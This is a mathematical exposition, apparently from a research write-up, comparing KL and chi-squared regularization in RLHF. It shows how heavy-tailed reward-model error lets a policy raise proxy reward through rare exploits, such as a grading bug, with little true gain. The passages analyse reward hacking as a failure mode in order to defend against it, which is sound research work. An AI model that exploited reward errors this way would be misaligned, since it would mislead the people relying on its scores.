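Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a heavy-tailed score can reach any average with almost no KL divergence. The theorem requires only a finite mean. Its three-step proof begins by shifting the scores so that their reference average is zero and picking a constant $c$ and a level $t>c$.

1. Multiply the probability of every output scoring above $t$ by the same factor, so that their total probability becomes $c/t$. Scale the other outputs down to compensate.
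2. This moves probability $c/t-P(U>t)$ from below $t$ to above it. The average score above $t$ exceeds the average below it by more than $t$, so the overall average rises by more than $c-t\,P(U>t)$. The subtracted term goes to zero as $t$ grows, because the mean is finite.
3. The density ratio takes only two values, one on each side of $t$. The outputs below $t$ contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence, and those above contribute at most $\frac ct\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}$. Because the tail is heavy, $P(U>t)$ is eventually larger than $e^{-at}$ for every $a>0$, so this contribution is eventually below $\frac ct\cdot at=ac$. Since $a$ can be as small as one likes, the KL divergence goes to zero.

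An exponential tail is the borderline case. With $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, the same construction needs about $c$ nats to raise the average by $c$, however large $t$ is.

For the Pareto term with $c=10$, the average rises by about 15 at any high level $t$. Raising $t$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 nats to 0.0003, so the gain per nat rises from about 100 to about 50,000. If the Pareto term is value, nearly all of this is true gain, and true gain per nat has no upper limit. If it is error, the true gain at $t=1{,}000$ is about 0.00003.

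Tightening the KL constraint doesn't help. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) reports the same problem in financial risk modelling, where even the smallest KL ball around a reference model with heavier than exponential tails contains models with an infinite mean. For example, a Pareto distribution with exponent 1 has an infinite mean, yet its KL divergence from a reference with exponent 3 is only $2-\log3\approx0.90$ nats. A policy whose scores follow the exponent-1 distribution 1% of the time, and the reference distribution otherwise, still has an infinite average score, and its KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.009 nats.

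Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a practical selection procedure in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. It draws $n$ samples, keeps the largest with probability $c/\log n$, and otherwise keeps one at random. The scores are Weibull variables with $P(U\ge x)=e^{-x^\theta}$ and $\theta<1$, which have a milder heavy tail than any power law. As $n$ grows, the mutual information between the choice and the samples, which is a KL divergence, stays bounded, while the expected score grows at least as fast as $(\log n)^{1/\theta-1}$. With $\theta=\tfrac12$, $c=1$ and a million samples, the procedure keeps the best sample about one time in fourteen. The average score rises from 2 to about 17, and the KL divergence of the resulting policy is below one nat.

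### From scores to language models

Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues applies the construction to a language model, where the penalty compares next-token distributions. It assumes that each token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF. The construction reweights each finished text by a factor that depends only on its score. Because texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence between the distributions of texts equals the KL divergence between the distributions of scores. The new policy's next-token probabilities are the conditional probabilities under the reweighted distribution of texts, so an ordinary language model can represent it.

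Theorem 2 covers light tails. If the true value is light-tailed and the KL divergence goes to zero, the true gain can't stay above zero. The proof by Kwa and colleagues ends with a continuity argument, but the inequality behind the Gaussian ceiling gives a more direct one. For any $\theta>0$ at which the average is finite,

$$\text{true gain}\le\frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{\theta}+\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta(V-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}V)}.$$

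Setting $\theta=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ sends both terms to zero with the KL divergence.

Together, the theorems show that catastrophic Goodhart is possible whenever the true value is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, regardless of how $V$ and $X$ depend on each other.

Training does not necessarily produce this outcome. With a fixed $\beta$, Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which could still let true value rise. They expect a true gain near zero when training holds the KL divergence at a target, because a policy can then raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, with little increase in KL divergence.

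### Why the score needs a cap

Exponential tilting has no optimal policy for a Pareto score, so it can't be compared directly with the linear rule here. Dey and Juneja (2012), in *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, had the same problem when fitting probabilities to fat-tailed assets, and solved it by replacing relative entropy (KL divergence) with a polynomial divergence. The chi-squared divergence is the polynomial divergence of order 2, up to a factor. The problem also goes away if the score is capped or the set of outputs is finite, as it is for any real model with a length limit.

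With a cap, the tilted policy exists but depends heavily on where the cap is. Take the Pareto score without the Gaussian term and cap it at 1,000, a value the reference policy reaches once in a billion outputs. At $\beta=60$ tilting gives about 2% of its probability to scores near the cap, and the average score is about 22. At $\beta=40$ it gives them 99%, and the average is about 980. The switch happens around

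$$\beta=\frac{B}{3\log B}$$

for a cap $B$, so doubling the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 moves the critical coefficient from 48 to 88. Under linear reweighting, the gain in average score is only 0.013 at $\beta=60$ and 0.019 at $\beta=40$.

Kruse and colleagues object that the choice of where to truncate a heavy-tailed model is always somewhat arbitrary. In reward design, choosing a cap also means judging whether the high scores are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its designer clips the reward, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

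### The chi-squared limit

Under a chi-squared constraint, the proxy gain has a ceiling that depends on the tail only through the variance. Since the weights average 1, the gain is the reference average of $(w-1)(U-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}U)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[U]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{ref}}(U)}=\sigma_U\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

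Equality holds when $w-1$ is proportional to $U-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}U$, which describes linear reweighting without a cut-off.

Statisticians call this the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound, as in *On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020). According to *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023), the chi-squared divergence equals the largest ratio, over all functions, of the squared difference in means to the variance under the reference distribution. So no smaller bound can hold for every reward. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a version that doesn't subtract the means and has $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ in place of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. That version is too loose for weak optimization because it allows a gain of one standard deviation even when the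 policy hasn't changed.

The same inequality holds for $V$ and $X$ separately. Error can inflate the score by at most $\sigma_X\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the true gain can't exceed $\sigma_V\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the Pareto–Gaussian example, a policy with $\chi^2=1$ can gain at most 0.87 through the Pareto term. This limit applies to score inflation if the Pareto term is error and to true gain if it is value.

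The ceiling rules out the construction in Theorem 1. Raising the chance of a score above $t$ to $c/t$ produces a chi-squared divergence of roughly

$$\frac{c^2}{t^2\,P(U>t)}.$$

If $U$ has finite variance, $t^2P(U>t)$ goes to zero, so the divergence grows without limit as $t$ increases. For the Pareto term with $c=10$, the divergence rises from 100,000 to 100 million as $t$ goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

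The protection from chi-squared regularization fails when the reward error has infinite variance. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that the heaviest tail a chi-squared ball permits has half the exponent of the reference distribution. A reference exponent of 3 becomes 1.5, which still gives a finite mean, but an exponent of 2 becomes 1, which gives an infinite mean.

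### The true gain from linear reweighting

When no output falls below the threshold, the linear weights are $w=1+(U-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}U)/\beta$. The true gain is the covariance of $w$ and $V$:

$$\text{true gain}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(U,V)}{\beta}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(X,V)}{\beta}.$$

If the error is uncorrelated with the true value $V$, the true gain is $\operatorname{Var}(V)/\beta$. The error must have finite variance, but its tail doesn't otherwise affect the gain. For example, a Gaussian error and a Pareto error with exponent 3 give the same true gain at the same $\beta$.

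A published guarantee leads to the same result. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define an acceptable proxy as one that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Their definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount where the reference policy rarely goes. Under this assumption Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that

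$$\text{true gain}\ge\sigma_V\left(r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}\right),$$

where $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations of $U$. The last square root measures how much of the reweighting is unrelated to the score, and in the worst case all of that works against the true reward. For linear weights without a cut-off, $g=\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and the penalty vanishes, leaving $r\sigma_V\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the error is uncorrelated with $V$, then $r=\sigma_V/\sigma_U$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}=\sigma_U/\beta$, so the guarantee equals $\operatorname{Var}(V)/\beta$ exactly.

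The formula seems to promise unlimited true gain as $\beta$ goes to zero, but the cut-off prevents that. For a Gaussian $V$ and any independent error, the gain with a cut-off has an exact form. Stein's lemma states that a Gaussian $V$ satisfies $\operatorname{Cov}(V,g(V))=\operatorname{Var}(V)\,\mathbb{E}[g'(V)]$. The weight has slope $1/\beta$ above the threshold $\tau$ and slope zero below it, so

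$$\text{true gain}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\beta}\,P(U>\tau)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[U-\tau\mid U>\tau]}.$$

The second form follows because the weights average 1 only if $\beta=P(U>\tau)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[U-\tau\mid U>\tau]$. The denominator is the mean excess, the average distance above the threshold among scores that exceed it.

The tail of the error determines how the mean excess changes as the threshold rises. With Gaussian error it shrinks, so the true gain grows without limit. With exponential error it approaches a constant, and the true gain levels off. With Pareto error it grows roughly in proportion to $\tau$, so the true gain eventually falls back to zero. With a standard Gaussian $V$ and the Pareto error with exponent 3, numerical integration gives:

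| $\beta$ | Outputs kept | Proxy gain | True gain | $\operatorname{Var}(V)/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 80% | 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.28 | 30% | 3.1 | 1.09 | 3.6 |
| 0.16 | 18% | 4.2 | 1.10 | 6.2 |
| 0.095 | 9.5% | 5.7 | 1.01 | 10.6 |
| 0.0052 | 0.11% | 28 | 0.21 | 194 |
| 0.00005 | 0.0001% | 300 | 0.02 | 20,000 |

The true gain peaks at about 1.1 and then declines while the proxy gain keeps rising. A chi-squared penalty therefore doesn't prevent catastrophic Goodhart at every strength. It keeps the proxy gain finite at each $\beta$, and optimization still increases true reward over a range of coefficients. But if $\beta$ is low enough, optimization selects outputs for their errors.

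If the Pareto term is value and the Gaussian term is error, the fourth column gives the inflation instead of the true gain, and nearly all of the proxy gain of 300 in the last row is real.

### One output in a million

To compare chi-squared regularization with tilting, suppose one output has a reference probability of one in a million and a score of 100,000, while every other output scores 0. The average score is 0.1. Both rules use $\beta=10{,}000$.

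Tilting multiplies the rare output's weight by $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$ before normalization. Its probability becomes

$$\frac{0.022026}{0.999999+0.022026}\approx0.02155.$$

Linear reweighting multiplies its probability by $1+(100{,}000-0.1)/10{,}000\approx11$. The other outputs keep almost all their weight, so the cut-off plays no part.

| | Tilting | Linear reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rare output | 2.2% | 0.0011% |
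| Gain in average score | 2,155 | 1.0 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.19 | 0.000016 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 464 | 0.0001 |

If the score reflects real value, the linear rule misses more than 99.9% of the true gain available from tilting at this coefficient. The linear rule's gain of 1 matches $\operatorname{Var}(V)/\beta$, since the variance is about 10,000.

Now suppose the score is an error, such as a bug in the grading code. If the output is as good as any other, both rules have a true gain of zero. If the output is worse than the others by $d$, tilting loses about $0.0216\,d$ on average and the linear rule loses about $0.00001\,d$. The ratio is again about 2,155, because both the benefit and the harm are proportional to how much probability a rule moves onto the rare output.

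The gap comes entirely from using the same coefficient. With only two outcomes, a policy that treats equal scores equally is determined by the probability of the rare output. Its KL divergence rises steadily as that probability increases above the reference level, so any two regularizers tuned to the same KL divergence choose the same policy. The linear rule matches tilting's 2.2% at $\beta\approx4.64$, and at $\beta=0.1$ or below it puts all its probability on the rare output. Zhang and colleagues describe the same limiting case for a fixed divergence budget, where the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring outputs once the budget is large enough. Here that requires a chi-squared divergence of 999,999.

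Tilting and the linear rule can really differ at equal KL divergence only if the ordinary outputs also vary in quality. Suppose the ordinary outputs' scores are standard Gaussian and entirely accurate, and one output in a million scores 20. Tilting at $\beta=1.8$ gives this output 5.4% of the probability, at a KL divergence of 0.68 nats. The linear rule gives it about 0.003% at the same KL divergence.

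| | Proxy gain | True gain if the 20 is deserved | True gain if that output is only average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.53 |
| Linear reweighting | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Most of the KL divergence from tilting comes from making the rare output more likely, while nearly all of the KL divergence from the linear rule comes from shifting probability toward better ordinary outputs. Compared with tilting, the linear rule gives 35% less true gain if the extreme score reflects real value, but twice as much if the score is an error. With Gaussian error, the linear rule never lost more than about a tenth of the true gain at equal KL divergence.

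### Selection above a threshold

The importance of the tail isn't specific to these penalties. It also matters when selection simply keeps the outputs above a score $t$. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues is the heavy-tailed counterpart of their Theorem 6, in which expected true value rises without limit as $t$ increases. It again takes $V$ and $X$ to be independent and $V$ to have a finite mean, but now $X$ is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It also assumes that for some $p>1$

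$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^p\,P(V>t)}{P(X>t)}=0,$$

so the tail of $V$ must be lighter by more than a factor of $t$. Under these conditions $\mathbb{E}[V\mid U\ge t]$ goes back to $\mathbb{E}[V]$. A score above a very high $t$ then almost always comes from one extreme error, which reveals almost nothing about $V$.

Kwa and colleagues checked this by simulating best-of-$n$ selection with up to 65,536 samples, setting the standard deviation of true value to twice that of the error. With Gaussian error, true value rose steadily with $n$. With lognormal or Student-$t$ errors, it rose and then fell, and the decline usually began at a few hundred or a thousand samples. With Lévy-distributed error, which has infinite variance, true value never rose noticeably above its starting level.

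Light tails alone don't guarantee success, though. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true value $V$ is standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and has mean zero at every value of $V$, but almost all outputs that pass a high threshold have $V$ between −1 and 1, because only those outputs have any error. As the threshold rises, their expected true value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs with $V$ near 1 need the smallest error to pass. The expected true value therefore stays bounded however strict the selection, so the conclusion of Theorem 6 can fail without independence.

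## Guarantees that assume no particular error shape

The calculations so far assumed a distribution for the error. Another argument for chi-squared regularization depends only on the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the reference policy. Fitting the reward model to comparisons of those answers keeps this error small. The chi-squared divergence then limits how much the error can grow when the policy changes.

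### How accuracy carries over to a new policy

Shift the scores so that the error averages zero under the reference policy, and write $\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[X^2]$. For a new policy with density ratio $w$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|X|=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[w|X|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[X^2]}=\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

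This is the transfer bound. Huang and colleagues call $1+\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$ the coverage coefficient, written $C_\pi$ here, because it measures how well the reference policy's answers cover those of the new policy. A policy that always gives one answer with reference probability $p$ has a coverage coefficient of $1/p$. Their version of the bound is about differences in score between two answers, because only these differences can be learned from comparisons. They show that $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

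No such bound exists in terms of $\varepsilon$ and the KL divergence. Suppose the reward model is exact except on one answer in a million, which it overrates by 1, so $\varepsilon=0.001$. A policy that gives this answer 5% of the time has an average error of 0.05, which is 50 times $\varepsilon$, at a KL divergence of 0.49 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about 2,500, so the transfer bound is also 0.05 and is tight here. If the reward model instead overrates one answer in a trillion, a policy can give that answer 2% of the time with slightly less KL divergence, and its average error is 20,000 times the new $\varepsilon$.

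### Bias and overoptimization

The transfer bound leads to a guarantee for true reward. Let $\hat\pi$ maximize the proxy reward minus $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence, and compare it with any other policy $\pi^*$, the comparator. Write $\hat\chi^2$ and $\chi_*^2$ for their chi-squared divergences from the reference policy. Because $\hat\pi$ is optimal,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U]\le\frac\beta2\left(\chi_*^2-\hat\chi^2\right).$$

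Substituting $U=V+X$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[V]\le-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[X]+\frac\beta2\chi_*^2+\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[X]-\frac\beta2\hat\chi^2\Big).$$

By the earlier ceiling on score inflation, the average error under any policy is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$ in size. The bracket is therefore at most $\varepsilon s-\beta s^2/2$ with $s=\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$, and this expression never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. Hence

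$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[V]\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi_*^2}+\frac\beta2\chi_*^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The middle term is the bias. It remains even if the reward model is perfect, so in this guarantee it measures the gain that chi-squared regularization gives up. The last term is the loss from overoptimization, and it grows as the penalty weakens. The first term, $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi_*^2}$, comes from error in the comparator's score and never exceeds the sum of the other two. The best coefficient is $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{\chi_*^2}$, which makes the bound $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi_*^2}$.

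The bias term can greatly overstate the loss. In the earlier Gaussian comparison at 0.98 nats, the linear rule gained 0.144 standard deviations less than tilting. If the scores contain no error, the bias term allows a loss of 1.21.

The same steps work for a KL penalty, with one important difference. The bias becomes $\beta$ times the comparator's KL divergence, and the overoptimization term becomes

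$$\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\big)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{X/\beta}\big].$$

This quantity depends on the error's tail as well as its mean square. In the one-in-a-million example with $\beta=0.05$, it is 0.31, while the chi-squared term $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ is 0.00001.

If the error is Gaussian under the reference policy, however, the KL term is exactly $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, the same as for chi-squared, and the KL penalty has a much smaller bias. For a comparator that always gives an answer the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, the bias is $6.9\beta$ under KL and about $500\beta$ under chi-squared. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the guarantee is $7.4\varepsilon$ under KL and $63\varepsilon$ under chi-squared. This comparison doesn't require the error to be independent of true value, so light tails alone are enough to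 give KL the better guarantee here.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turn this argument into a training method, chi-squared preference optimization, by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that exponential tilting can be inverted:

$$U=\beta\log w+\text{constant}.$$

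The constant cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's, so DPO replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta\log w$ and adjusts the policy until these implied scores fit the raters' choices.

Chi-squared preference optimization replaces $\log w$ with

$$\phi(w)=w+\log w,$$

the derivative of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+w\log w$ up to a constant. The penalty is therefore the sum of half the chi-squared divergence and the KL divergence. The KL part is needed because the cut-off under chi-squared alone would prevent the inversion.

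The combined penalty still stops any weight from growing exponentially. Weights average 1, so some answer has $w\le1$ and therefore $\phi(w)\le1$. If scores span a range $R$, the largest weight satisfies

$$w_{\max}+\log w_{\max}\le1+\frac R\beta.$$

Since $w_{\max}\ge1$, $\log w_{\max}$ is nonnegative, so $w_{\max}\le1+R/\beta$, the same bound as for linear reweighting. Huang and colleagues prove both this bound and the bound of $e^{R/\beta}$ for KL alone, up to constant factors.

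Their Theorem 3.1 has the same three parts as the bound derived above. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained policy satisfies, for every comparator at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[V]\lesssim V_{\max}e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}L}{n}}+\beta C_{\pi^*}+\frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R}L}{\beta n},\qquad L=\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

Here $R$ is at least 1 and bounds the true rewards, $V_{\max}$ bounds the differences between implied scores, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\lesssim$ omits constant factors. The guarantee applies to true reward, without subtracting the penalty. The bias term is $\beta C_{\pi^*}$, so the guarantee is weak against a comparator whose answers are rare under the reference policy. If the comparator always gives one good answer that has reference probability one in a million, the bias term is a million times $\beta$.

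The theorem is more useful for its rates than for its numerical bounds, because the factor $e^{4R}$ is already about 500 million at $R=5$. Huang and colleagues attribute this exponential factor to the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters almost always make the same choice when two rewards are far apart, so an extra comparison adds little information. The rate is still an advantage over DPO's, because the amount of data needed depends on how well the reference policy covers the comparator, while the corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

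The guarantee also assumes that a single score explains the raters' preferences. If raters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the natural target is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Theorem 7.1 of Huang and colleagues gives two problems in which the reference policy covers such a target well, yet every algorithm, whatever penalty it uses, has an expected gap of at least 1/8 in one of them, however many comparisons it uses.

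### Four answers and too little data

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers and $n$ comparisons. With $n=10{,}000$:

| Answer | Reference probability | True value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.00005 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.00005 | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 0.4999 | 0 | 0 |

The learner considers two reward functions, the true one and another that swaps the values of the good and bad answers. There is about a 13% chance that neither answer appears in any of the comparisons. In that case, the two reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one, as in the last column. It can't tell which answer is good, but it could still match the baseline, which has a coverage coefficient of 2.

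DPO applies exponential tilting to the wrong scores. At $\beta=0.05$, it gives the bad answer a probability of 69% and cuts the baseline answer's from 50% to 31%. Huang and colleagues note that the example reproduces a known problem with DPO, in which training can make even preferred answers less likely. Linear reweighting at the same coefficient gives the bad answer a probability of 0.06%. The middle columns of the table below show how far each policy's true value falls below the baseline's 0.5.

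| $\beta$ | Tilting, filler worth 0 | Linear, filler worth 0 | Tilting, filler worth 0.4 | Linear, filler worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.0013 | 0.500 | 0.0013 |
| 0.05 | 0.344 | 0.0003 | 0.334 | 0.0003 |
| 0.109 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that no $\beta$ gives DPO a good trade-off. For this example, however, their proof covers only $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$, about 0.054, and they refer to a more elaborate construction for larger $\beta$. The simple example doesn't support the conclusion by itself, because at $\beta=1/\log n\approx0.109$ tilting falls only 0.010 short. That shortfall is about $1/\sqrt n$, which matches the rate their theorem guarantees for chi-squared preference optimization.

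The conclusion does hold if the filler is worth 0.4 and has a score of 0.4, as in the last two columns. Tilting then needs a small $\beta$ to separate the baseline from the filler, but a small $\beta$ moves probability to the bad answer. Its shortfall is at least 0.032 for every $\beta$, not much better than the reference policy's 0.05, while linear reweighting can reduce it to 0.0003 or less. If the gap between baseline and filler shrinks like $1/\log n$ as data accumulate, so does tilting's best shortfall. The linear rule with $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ has a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is exponentially small in $\log n$.

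But the example covers only the case where the learner picks the wrong reward function. If it picks the right one, the good answer gets the high score. In the original version with $\beta=0.05$, tilting then achieves a true value of 0.84 and linear reweighting 0.50. The learner can't tell the two cases apart from the data. If they are equally likely, both rules average 0.50, because linear reweighting does 0.34 better than tilting in the first case and 0.34 worse in the second.

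### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true gain that doesn't depend on how anyone fitted the reward. It needs only the positive correlation $r$ in their definition of a proxy. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations from their reference averages, and call them $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$. Then

$$\tilde U=r\tilde V+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,N,$$

where $N$ has unit variance and is uncorrelated with $\tilde V$. Under a new policy the average of $N$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, by Cauchy–Schwarz again. Taking averages and solving for the true gain gives their Theorem 5.1:

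$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_V}\ge\frac1r\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations. The inequality of Liu, Sun and Zheng given earlier is sharper.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that maximizing the theorem's right-hand side provably avoids lowering true reward below the reference policy's, but that guaranteeing an improvement is difficult in general. For example, the correlation between score and true reward may come from differences between prompts. If answers to easy prompts have both high scores and high true rewards, the two can correlate strongly even when the higher-scoring answer to any single prompt is the worse one. The policy can't choose its prompts, so optimizing the score would then lower true reward.

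The theorem also covers agents that act over many steps, where $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action. Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost all penalties on action probabilities alone fail to give such a bound, because small changes in behaviour can accumulate and lead to very different situations. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

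### Why the worst case and the average favour different rules

Take the independent Gaussian model with error making up a fifth of the score's variance, so $r=0.894$, and hold the KL divergence at 0.98 nats:

| | Tilting | Linear reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain, in $\sigma_U$ | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 6.06 | 2.14 |
| True gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues, in $\sigma_V$ | 0.33 | 0.67 |
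| True gain guaranteed by the sharper inequality, in $\sigma_V$ | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Actual true gain with independent Gaussian error, in $\sigma_V$ | 1.25 | 1.12 |

The guarantee for the linear rule is about twice as large, but its actual gain is 10% smaller. These results are consistent because a guarantee must hold for every error consistent with the correlation, including one concentrated on the outputs that the policy makes more likely.

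For tilting, the case that attains the sharper bound has a true value that falls exponentially as the score rises. An output with a score 4 standard deviations above average would have a true value 17 standard deviations below average. Such outputs are so rare under the reference policy that the overall correlation between score and true value is still 0.894. In the worst case for the linear rule, an output with the same score would have a true value 1.2 standard deviations above average. The Gaussian model rules out both cases by assuming that the error is independent of true value.

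Independence is therefore the assumption to question. Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice, and they warn in section 5.2 of their paper that their results for light-tailed error no longer hold if independence is weakened in intuitive ways. They illustrate this with the earlier counterexample, where error occurs only when true value lies between −1 and 1.

Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain why the gold reward fell in earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, even though the open reward models in their own study appeared light-tailed. They suggest that answers with a high error may also have features that people dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavy-tailed error.

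Dependence alone can produce such a decline. Suppose, for example, that the score $s$ is standard Gaussian and measures something that helps only up to a point, such as the amount of detail in an answer. Let the true value be $V=s-s^2/5$. The error is then $s^2/5$, which has an exponential tail and so counts as light-tailed here. The correlation between score and true value is 0.96. Tilting to raise the average score by $a$ changes the average true value by $a-a^2/5$. This gain peaks at 1.25 when $a=2.5$ and returns to zero when $a=5$, at a KL divergence of 12.5 nats.

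| KL (nats) | True gain, tilting | True gain, linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 2.18 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| 4.16 | 1.22 | 1.41 |

Linear reweighting does 5% to 15% better at each of these KL divergences because it spreads the scores less and so produces fewer answers with far too much detail. It also can't prevent the decline if the penalty is weak enough. So a light tail doesn't establish that tilting is the better rule, even when the score tracks true value closely under the reference policy.

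### Faster learning of the penalized objective

Several recent theorems also favour chi-squared penalties, but they measure success differently. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, ask how much data a learner needs to come within $\delta$ of the highest possible value of

$$\text{true value}-\beta\times\text{divergence}.$$

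The learner sees a fixed set of answers from the reference policy with noisy rewards. Under a KL penalty, the data it needs grows like $1/(\beta\delta)$ times a coverage coefficient for the optimal policy. A lower bound shows that some problems require such a factor, which for rewards between 0 and 1 can reach $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, or about 148 at $\beta=0.05$. Under a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence, or other penalties whose function $f$ is strongly convex, the data needed grows like $1/(\beta\delta)$ with no coverage factor.

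They tested this on simulated bandit problems, in which a learner picks one option at a time, and on a task built from images of handwritten digits. In the simulations, poor coverage left a lasting gap under the KL penalty but made little difference under chi-squared with enough data. On the image task, the gap also closed under KL, but more slowly than under chi-squared.

The coverage factor disappears because a strong penalty keeps both the learned policy and the optimal one close to the reference policy. In the notation used above, if the fitted reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, the policy trained with half the chi-squared penalty falls short in the penalized objective by at most

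$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

This says nothing about how much true value the penalized optimum itself gives up. For a comparator with divergence $\chi_*^2$, converting to true value adds the bias back:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[V]\le\frac\beta2\chi_*^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

To bring this below $\delta$, the learner needs $\beta$ of order $\delta/\chi_*^2$ and therefore $\varepsilon^2$ of order $\delta^2/\chi_*^2$. Since $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks like $1/n$, the number of samples needed grows like $\chi_*^2/\delta^2$, which again has both the coverage factor and the slower rate, in agreement with Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues themselves note that learning to maximize reward without a penalty requires at least order $1/\delta^2$ samples.

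Wu and colleagues study a learner that collects new comparisons as it trains. Over $T$ rounds, their algorithms have a total shortfall of order $\log T$ or a final shortfall of order $1/T$, again in the penalized objective. Their bounds are smaller for the penalty $w\log w+(w-1)^2$ than for KL alone. One constant in the bounds is 1 for KL, while for the mixed penalty it is the average of $w/(1+2w)$ under the reference policy, which is at most $1/3$.

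But close to the reference policy, the mixed penalty is three times as strong as KL with the same coefficient, and tripling the KL coefficient would reduce the bound by the same factor. The mixed penalty produced smaller gaps than KL in their simulations, which used 10 possible actions. But each gap is the distance to that penalty's own optimum, so a smaller gap doesn't imply a higher true reward.

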